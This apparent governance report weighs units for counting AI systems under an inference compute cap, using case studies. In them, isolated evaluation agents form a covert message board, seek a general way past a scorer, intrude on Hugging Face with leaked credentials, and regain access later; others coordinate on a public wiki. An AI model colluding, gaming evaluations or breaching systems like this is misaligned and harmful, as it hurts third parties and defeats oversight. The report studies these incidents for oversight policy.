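At first the agents mostly asked one another about their own tasks. They soon had answers to submit but wrongly expected an automatic scorer to reject them, so hundreds of agents began looking for a general way to get a passing score. On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder took over the founder's notes and started handing out work.

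On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Many agents expected Hugging Face to hold information about the scorer. Early the next morning, one of them extracted data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

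### Whether the agents formed a group

The agents on the board showed all four signs of collective agency, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. They certainly exchanged information. Evidence of a common goal comes from Wijk and colleagues, who had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list the reasons stated in each agent's written reasoning.

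| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, but with 97 out of 100, many could be wrong without changing the conclusion. The agents shared the goal only in a limited sense, since most of them also stood to gain a pass on their own task.

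Agents divided the work into what they called lanes and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. The conventions sometimes failed. One agent, for example, announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead.

Joint results are harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task and produced results only the others could use. A lone agent could not have done this. But as of 13 July the group had not yet found its general way to pass, and nobody has run the same tasks with truly separate agents.

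The incident is also relevant to Drexler's argument that narrow channels between AI systems make collusion harder. OpenAI had given these agents no channel, but a single shared service was enough to create one.

### Agents instead of FLOP/s

Neither report gives a figure for the computing power the group used, and OpenAI removed some numbers, including the agents' budgets, from the investigators' report. The comparisons below therefore count agents instead.

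As a rough estimate, if all 1,200 agents had run at once, each writing 100 tokens per second on a model that uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, their output would have taken 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Including new input, at the input-to-output ratio that Vartziotis and colleagues measured for coding, brings the total to about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or a third of the proposed reporting level. On these assumptions, the group would have needed nearly 350,000 agents to reach the cap.

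A larger model would raise the estimate, but even with one ten times the size, the group would have used less than 4 per cent of the cap. The incident can therefore show whether a unit includes the right agents, but it gives no reason to think that a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would have stopped them.

### What each unit would have counted

A count by operator includes the whole group, because every agent ran for OpenAI, but it also includes everything else the company runs. On the figures above, the group would have made up about a thousandth of the 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s estimated earlier for OpenAI's inference. An official watching that total would not have seen the group appear on 8 July or shrink on 12 July.

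Counting by shared weights works better here than it did for the sample provider. OpenAI searched the test's transcripts for the board's address and gave the investigators the 1,196 that matched. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Among the agents that took part in the attack, about 95 per cent used the internal model and about 5 per cent used Sol.

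The internal model's total would have included nine in ten of the group's agents, plus any agents on that model that never found the board. It would have included no public users, because only a few OpenAI staff used the model. The other 122 agents would have been counted with GPT-5.6 Sol's public traffic, where they would not have stood out.

These shares depend partly on how many agents OpenAI started on each model, so they do not prove that the internal model was more inclined to join. But other evidence suggests that its training mattered. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents. The company's later review found that some models had, in rare cases, learned during training to use improvised channels, and that further training reinforced the habit. This supports the argument from shared dispositions, since it helps explain why separate copies started using the board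 so readily.

The weights were also a convenient basis for shutting the agents down. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work on the internal model's family, although it then found one little-used version still running and stopped it on 29 July. But the group's work could continue on different weights. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's own systems. Under a count by weights, these later agents would have been a new system.

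The agents had no customer account, so counting by account gives no total for them. The nearest equivalent was a package-store login that many research jobs shared until OpenAI withdrew it in early July. Counting by that login would have put a large part of the company's research in one total.

The result of counting by task depends on which task officials use. If they use the task OpenAI assigned each agent, the group is split across many small units. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, but the large projects joined agents with different tasks. If officials treat the whole ExploitGym evaluation as one task, the unit contains tens of thousands of agents, and the group made up at most 6 per cent of them.

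The goal the agents actually pursued identifies the group well, but it did not exist when OpenAI started them, and it kept changing. By 10 July, most messages concerned ways to get past the scorer, and by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent concerned Hugging Face. An honest declaration of the agents' goal on 7 July would therefore not have helped to identify the group. The compute causal graph would have joined the agents whose messages changed one another's work, but somebody would have had to trace those messages first.

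Counting by coordinating agent captures part of the group. OpenAI started every agent separately, so a tree based only on which agent started which would give 1,200 systems of one agent each. A tree based on assignments links more of the agents. The agent that took over the founder's notes sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received an assignment that descended from one of its own.

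If that sample is representative, the tree held about 360 of the 1,200 agents, although a sample of 30 is consistent with anything from about 200 to 570. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, when others took over directing the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified eleven main coordinators, all of which had stopped by early on 12 July. The table of reasons suggests that most agents did not need an order to join. Officials could have merged the coordinators' trees because results passed between them, but they would then have been grouping agents by their messages.

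### Grouping runs by observed communication

A more direct rule would group two runs together when information from one affects the other's work. The investigation is a good test of this rule because OpenAI assembled the transcripts in two ways.

The first set held about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The second set came from the simple search for the board's address, which found the group that the first search had mostly missed. Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in their transcripts. For 93 of those, they found the exact action that sent the message.

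The rule still needs careful wording. Every agent in the evaluation could use the package store, so a rule that grouped all users of a shared service would have included tens of thousands of agents. Counting entries in the store would not have been enough either. The part of the store that served as the board held about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million of them belonged to messages or files that agents sent one another. A person or program had to look at the entries to tell which ones did. That raised no privacy problem in OpenAI's own tests, but it would if the agents belonged to customers.

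Grouping the agents by communication also includes agents that didn't take part in the attack. About 500 of the 1,200 never did, and some used the board only for help with their own task. This is acceptable for an inference cap, because the cap concerns the capacity to act together and any of these agents could have joined the attack within minutes. A rule for assigning blame would have to separate them from the attackers. The agents also used several other channels, but the investigators think these carried only a small minority of the communication, so looking only at the board would miss little of it.

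The investigation took three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 of model use. By the end, they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, which is 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. On that assumption, the compute available for investigating the group was larger than the estimate for the group.

Wijk and colleagues also left most of the reading to AI agents, and they warn that the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information, and the investigators could not query the internal model. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had altered, though as far as anyone could tell they did this only in small tests. All this does little to weaken the list of members, which is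 based on tracing messages. The share of assignments is less certain because it compares counts from two classification methods.

### When the group could have been known

OpenAI had signs of the problem well before the attack. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board during a training run in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. The store failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the new board appeared on 8 July.

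The people in charge of incident response did not yet understand what the messages meant. An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had announced four days earlier.

Suppose a rule had required an alert whenever 50 supposedly separate runs exchanged messages (the number is invented). The alert would have gone off in the early hours of 9 July, about two days before the break-in. OpenAI thinks the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have brought in its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a formal trigger for escalation.

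Periodic reports would have been too slow. Aguirre's proposal begins with quarterly estimates, and this group formed, attacked another company and largely dispersed within five days.

### The public wiki

Investigators of another case had to work from outside. DseWiki is an old German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Between May and July 2026, agents with timed web-research tasks left one another answers on it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had chosen.

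Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the timeline. Agents began posting links on the wiki on 24 May, and a human moderator removed the links on 2 June. About 13,000 edits followed in the week after 16 June. When the moderator deleted more pages, agents made backup copies and told others where to find them. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

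The outside researchers had only the agents' posts and the site's logs. About 98.5 per cent of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses, but so do many other companies. The researchers had to make an educated guess that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company later confirmed it.

Other sites have no such confirmation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported in September that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, and the volunteers had not traced the activity on most of the sites to any company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki.

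The number of agents is uncertain too. In the Hugging Face case, investigators checked names against transcripts and found that a name usually belonged to one agent. Outsiders could not do this for the wiki, where one agent may have used several names.

The wiki agents also look less like a single group than those in the Hugging Face incident, because the evidence that they shared a goal is weaker. They exchanged information, and the backup copies served all of them, but trading answers to test questions mainly helps each agent with its own work. Neither Willison nor Ars Technica describes a coordinator or a large joint project.

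OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki and Hugging Face cases were unrelated. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers also attribute the later discoveries on other websites to a separate group. Counting by operator would still have put the wiki agents and the Hugging Face agents in one total, because both ran for OpenAI in the same months. Grouping by communication would have counted them separately unless someone found messages between them.

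That method could miss a connection through the model's weights. Willison asks how so many agents found the same obscure wiki, and suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If so, some copies were connected in this way before they read any messages.

Investigators may get better at this work. *How good are slop vestigators* introduces *MessageBoardAuditBench*, which uses the wiki's logs to test how well AI models can reproduce the original findings. The benchmark's makers expect outside audits of AI laboratories to rely heavily on AI labour.

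### How far two test cases reach

Both groups arose in OpenAI's training or testing, under conditions that few customers would create. In the Hugging Face case, the company had switched off safeguards and given persistent agents impossible tasks and long running times. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its production software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The incident shows that a thousand copies that were supposed to be isolated can form a working group within days, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

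Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to build their own channels more often as they become more capable. That is plausible, but two discoveries at one company in one summer are too few to show a trend, especially since people started looking for such groups only after the first one became public.

The test is also harsher on some units than a cap would be in practice. Customers' agents have accounts, and a firm that deliberately builds a large team of agents will often give it a lead agent and keep records of assignments. The two units that rely on these features failed here, but that shows only that they don't cover groups nobody planned.

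The table applies the scoring sheet's standard to the four signs of collective agency in the Hugging Face case. It leaves out the practical questions because the agents had no customers whose privacy was at stake and nobody was trying to stay under a cap.

| Unit | Hugging Face incident | Mark on the four signs | Public wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole group, at perhaps a thousandth of OpenAI's total | Fair | The whole group, in the same total as the Hugging Face agents |
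| Shared weights | Nine in ten under the internal model, the rest among GPT-5.6 Sol's users | Fair | Posts alone cannot identify the weights |
| Customer account | Nothing to count | Poor | Only names that the agents chose |
| Task as assigned | The group scattered over many tasks | Poor | Separate timed tasks |
| Task as pursued | The group, once someone had read the messages | Good | A weaker common goal, mainly trading answers |
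| Coordinating agent | About three in ten under the best-documented coordinator | Fair | No coordinator reported |
| Observed communication | Nearly all of the 1,200 | Good | The agents that posted, but not the company that ran them |

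## Combining the units in one rule

None of the five units does well on both parts of the test. The task is the best guide to which agents work together but the hardest unit to administer. A rule can combine units so that one covers another's gaps. Its drafters have to choose the cap and the units together, because a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s restricts different people depending on what counts as one system.

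### Five counts of the same traffic

Each cell in this table gives the total that a stream's copies fall under.

| Stream | Operator | Shared weights | Customer account | Task | Coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹² |
| b. Coding app | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| c. Research project | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ (M) and 1 × 10¹⁹ (N) | Not counted | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
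| d. Outside project | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Any total over 10²⁰? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s restricts ordinary chat if systems are counted by operator or by weights. A company that ran only a chat service on model M would reach the cap at about 17 million simultaneous sessions, even if its users had no connection to each other. If systems are counted by task, the same cap stops nothing. The research project runs at a fifth of the cap, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run averaged 12 per cent of it on the highest of the earlier estimates. A legislature that set the number but let a regulator choose the unit would not know whether it had banned large chat services or nothing.

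If compute is counted by operator, any cap high enough to allow the chat service is too high to restrict the research project. A cap on each task can be much lower, because a single chat session uses so little compute. Under a task cap of 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the research project would have to shrink from 1 million agents to 750,000. The outside project, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, would be legal even if officials knew about all 20,000 of its accounts, and it could grow by half before it reached the cap. The Navier–Stokes run would probably have been legal too, although its peak compute use may have been higher than its average.

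Speed limits are a poor tool against small groups, whatever the unit. By a rough estimate, the Hugging Face group used 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 2 per cent of this lower cap. A cap low enough to restrict that group would limit every project to about 17,500 fast agents, and would have stopped the Navier–Stokes run on all but the lowest estimate.

The law's initial cap will also go out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article about training thresholds, cites research in which better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Assuming inference improves at the same rate, a group running at 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in three years could do what takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s today. The law therefore needs a schedule for lowering the cap, or an agency with the power to lower it.

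### Four ways to draft the rule

The four designs differ mainly in who has to prove what.

| Design | Burden of proof | What operators must log |
|---|---|---|
| One unit with exemptions | The operator shows that traffic qualifies for an exemption | Chips in use and tokens for each product |
| Several caps at once | The regulator shows that a total exceeds its cap | Chips, accounts, and which agent started which |
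| Presumption that everything is one system | The operator shows that parts of its traffic are separate | Every file store, tool and network that runs share |
| Low reporting threshold, with grouping on evidence | The regulator shows that runs coordinate | Usage above the threshold, and records of contact between runs |

**One unit with exemptions.** The simplest draft counts all of the operator's inference compute except ordinary chat. The sample provider's total then falls from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is legal under the original cap. Companies already know this kind of rule, since the US export rule on remote access exempts recommender systems.

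The exemption is hard to word. If the law exempts "chat products", an operator can put a thousand cooperating agents behind a chat window. Exempting only isolated sessions, which cannot read anything another session has written, is safer. Even then, the remaining total mixes the coding app's unrelated developers with two real projects, and the provider could make room for a larger research project by dropping the app. Providers would request another exemption for every new product, and officials would be judging product designs for as long as the law lasted.

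A law could set several caps at once, such as 10²¹ FLOP/s for an operator, 2 × 10¹⁹ for an account, and 1.5 × 10¹⁹ for a coordinating agent and everything under it (these numbers are invented). The sample provider's research project exceeds the third cap. The coding app uses half of its account limit, and the chat service is well below its limits.

The argument for this design is that someone who evades one cap may run into another. If staff split the research project into 1,000 smaller trees, each tree would comply with the third limit, but the operator's limit would still apply. That limit is loose, though. The provider's other traffic uses 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which leaves 8.9 × 10²⁰ for the divided project, nearly sixty times what the law allows a single tree. Lowering the operator's limit would leave less for the project but would soon restrict chat again. Setting every cap at 10²⁰ would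 make the other caps redundant for a provider like this one, because its operator total would always reach the limit first.

This design also requires the most records, and legislators have to defend three numbers instead of one. The outside project stays under all three caps because it has many small accounts and no coordinating agent.

**A presumption that everything is one system.** Under this rule, the sample provider's entire 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s counts as one system unless the provider can show that some of it is separate. It can show that its serving software keeps chat sessions apart, which removes stream a and leaves 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It can't show the same for the 20,000 accounts in stream d, because it doesn't know where their agents store results. Those accounts therefore stay in the total even before anyone discovers that they belong to one project.

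Under a cap of 1.5 × 10¹⁹, the provider would also have to show that each developer's program is separate and that the research project has no link to the outside accounts. Even then, the research project alone would be over the cap.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human places the burden similarly in its proposal on legal liability. Developers of highly autonomous and general AI would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they were not at fault. They could avoid it by staying below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps and supplying credible estimates of their training compute and highest inference rate. A tenth of the inference cap is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so the research project would not qualify for the exemption.

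The presumption's weakness is that an operator can sincerely but wrongly believe its runs are separate. OpenAI gave each ExploitGym agent its own closed environment and could have presented that as proof of separation, although the shared package store connected them. Operators should therefore have to list everything that one run can write to and another can read.

Even that list is incomplete if agents have web access. Agents with separate tasks left each other answers on a public wiki, so a strict reading would count all agents that can post on the web as one system. A workable rule would probably cover only the stores and networks an operator controls, and would miss groups of agents that communicate elsewhere.

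The paperwork would be heavy for a small company, but the presumption need only apply to operators whose whole total exceeds the cap.

**A low reporting threshold.** Operators could report every account or project above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and officials would add runs together only when they had evidence of coordination. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using training compute thresholds this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and not as an end in itself. This design burdens ordinary users least, since officials start with a handful of reports.

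The sample provider would file two reports. Officials would look into the coding app, find half a million unrelated programs and leave it alone. They would treat the research project as one system at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Nobody would report the outside project, because each of its accounts is at 1/2,000 of the threshold. The Hugging Face group was at about a third of it.

Regulators would carry the burden of proof while knowing less than anyone else involved. They would depend on operators to alert them when supposedly separate runs exchange messages, and to keep records long enough for an investigation. A law could ease this by shifting the burden partway through. Once officials showed that some runs were sharing results through a store, the operator would have to show that the other runs with access to it were not. This would give officials the benefit of the presumption without applying it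 to every chat user from the start.

### Checking the counts

Operators write most of the records on which these designs depend. A regulator can test the records in four ways.

| Check | How a failure shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sum of the task counts with a meter on the hardware | The chips did more work than the declared tasks account for | Repeated operations and failed requests |
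| Sample internal runs that have no task label | A run's instructions or files belong to a large project that nobody declared | Staff forgot to label it |
| Look for clusters of jobs just below a threshold | Many jobs of similar size start and stop together | Customers set budgets to stay within the law |
| Link accounts | Accounts with common payments, timing or instructions exceed the cap together | Customers share a reseller or a template |

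**Comparing tasks with hardware.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the first check compute accounting. An operator adds up its declared and verified work and shows that its chips had too little capacity left for a violation. The sample provider's tasks should add up to 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the meter shows 1.6 × 10²⁰, an undeclared project larger than the research project may be running.

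The meter has to be independent of the operator's logs. Aguirre would require chips in fast clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive readings from the hardware. Under a later international agreement, the hardware would report its use directly to an international agency as well as to its owner.

The total an operator declares may still differ from the total its chips performed, even if the operator is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. If officials had to allow for a gap that wide in inference, the sample provider could hide 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than three times the compute of its research project.

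*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests ways to narrow the gap. Inspectors can calculate how many operations the declared model and code should need, or run parts of the work again and read the chips' counters. But if inspectors deliberately estimate high to avoid missing anything, honest operators may be unable to account for all the compute attributed to them.

Even a meter accurate to 5 per cent (an invented figure) could miss 325,000 fast agents at the sample provider. The Hugging Face group would have made up about 0.3 per cent of the provider's total, so this check can find a large missing project but not a small one.

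**Telling training from inference.** The meter reading also has to be divided between training and inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. Software that had learned only from declared inference and idle time detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

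The method depends on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson left out idle time entirely, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake. The greater danger is that an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the reference. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of legitimate work that set the alarm level, and the software then missed one form of hidden training completely. The alarm still worked more than 99 per cent of the time on ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it that way would not have noticed the problem.

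Under an inference cap, operators would gain by hiding inference inside declared training. Kimpson tested the reverse, so the method may not work as well here. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million weights. Even a perfect version of the method would only separate kinds of computation and could not show which project the inference served.

Inspectors can choose internal runs at random, in proportion to the compute they use, and read the instructions each run was given. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of a company's internal compute serves an undeclared project. Inspectors who draw sixty runs then have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from that project. This intrudes less on privacy than reading customers' chats, because the text belongs to the company under inspection.

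Small groups are again hard to find. The Hugging Face agents used perhaps a thousandth of OpenAI's inference, so inspectors sampling from everything the company ran would need about 3,000 draws for the same chance of finding them. The inspectors would also have to recognise what they had found. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the package store as a message board and let the evaluation continue.

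**Clusters and linked accounts.** Jobs may cluster just below any legal threshold, including the one at which a customer has to declare a task. If that threshold were 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the sample provider could split its research project into 2,500 jobs of 8 × 10¹⁵ each and declare none of them. A search for jobs of equal size would find them quickly. Under a task cap of 1.5 × 10¹⁹, the provider would only need to split the project into two jobs of 10¹⁹, which would not stand out. Officials would have to notice that the two jobs shared files.

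Linking accounts relies on the signs that operators already use to detect distillation networks. Finance law has common-control tests for a similar purpose. For example, US position limits in commodity futures apply to the combined positions of all accounts whose trading one person controls. When a group splits its work across several cloud providers, officials have to combine the providers' records, because each provider sees only its own share.

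### Outside evaluators as auditors

Internal runs have no customers to complain or compare invoices, so someone has to check them from inside the company. In 2026 the leading developers began to let outsiders in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.

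Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic says one reason for showing information to evaluators is that some of it, such as information about compute, is too commercially sensitive to publish.

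The public might therefore get a verdict on a cap without the figures behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was also allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. An inference cap would need a stronger arrangement, in which the regulator receives the full report even if the public does not.

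OpenAI's evaluators have narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work limited to OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

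NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

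OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so these teams are not responsible for adding up FLOP/s. But an auditor of internal runs would need much of the same access. A team that reads records of internal use to check for misbehavior by models could also notice separate runs exchanging messages.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who came for six weeks a year would also most likely have missed the July group, which formed and largely dispersed within five days. Auditors for a cap would need a permanent presence, or at least logs that survive until they arrive, and they would have to choose for themselves which runs to examine.

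They would also need money that doesn't come from the company they audit. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

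### An operator with the resources of a state

Auditing and accurate logging depend on an operator's cooperation. Ansari rated the same twenty controls against a deployer (the party that runs the model) with the resources of a state, and judged seventeen inadequate and three partly effective. Those three are rate limits, signed tool calls, and secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a chip that can prove what software they are running.

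The controls fail because a state can run a model on its own machines, outside the commercial platforms that meter and filter use. Token metering fails for the same reason, which removes most of the evidence for counting systems by weights, account, task or coordinating agent.

Less powerful deployers are also hard to control. Of Ansari's 60 ratings of controls against deployers, across all three levels of resources, only 11 are adequate, and nine of those concern deployers with the fewest resources. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, since a second rater checked only a sample of seven, and only for how ready each control was. But whatever the exact scores, the controls fail because an operator that owns the meter can falsify its readings.

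Ansari expects hardware controls, export controls and international agreements to fill the gap. Kimpson's current probe would help only if inspectors could enter the building and attach it. Without access, outsiders can estimate how many chips a state has from sales and electricity use, as Epoch AI does for companies. That gives a rough ceiling on the operator's total but doesn't provide a count by any other unit.
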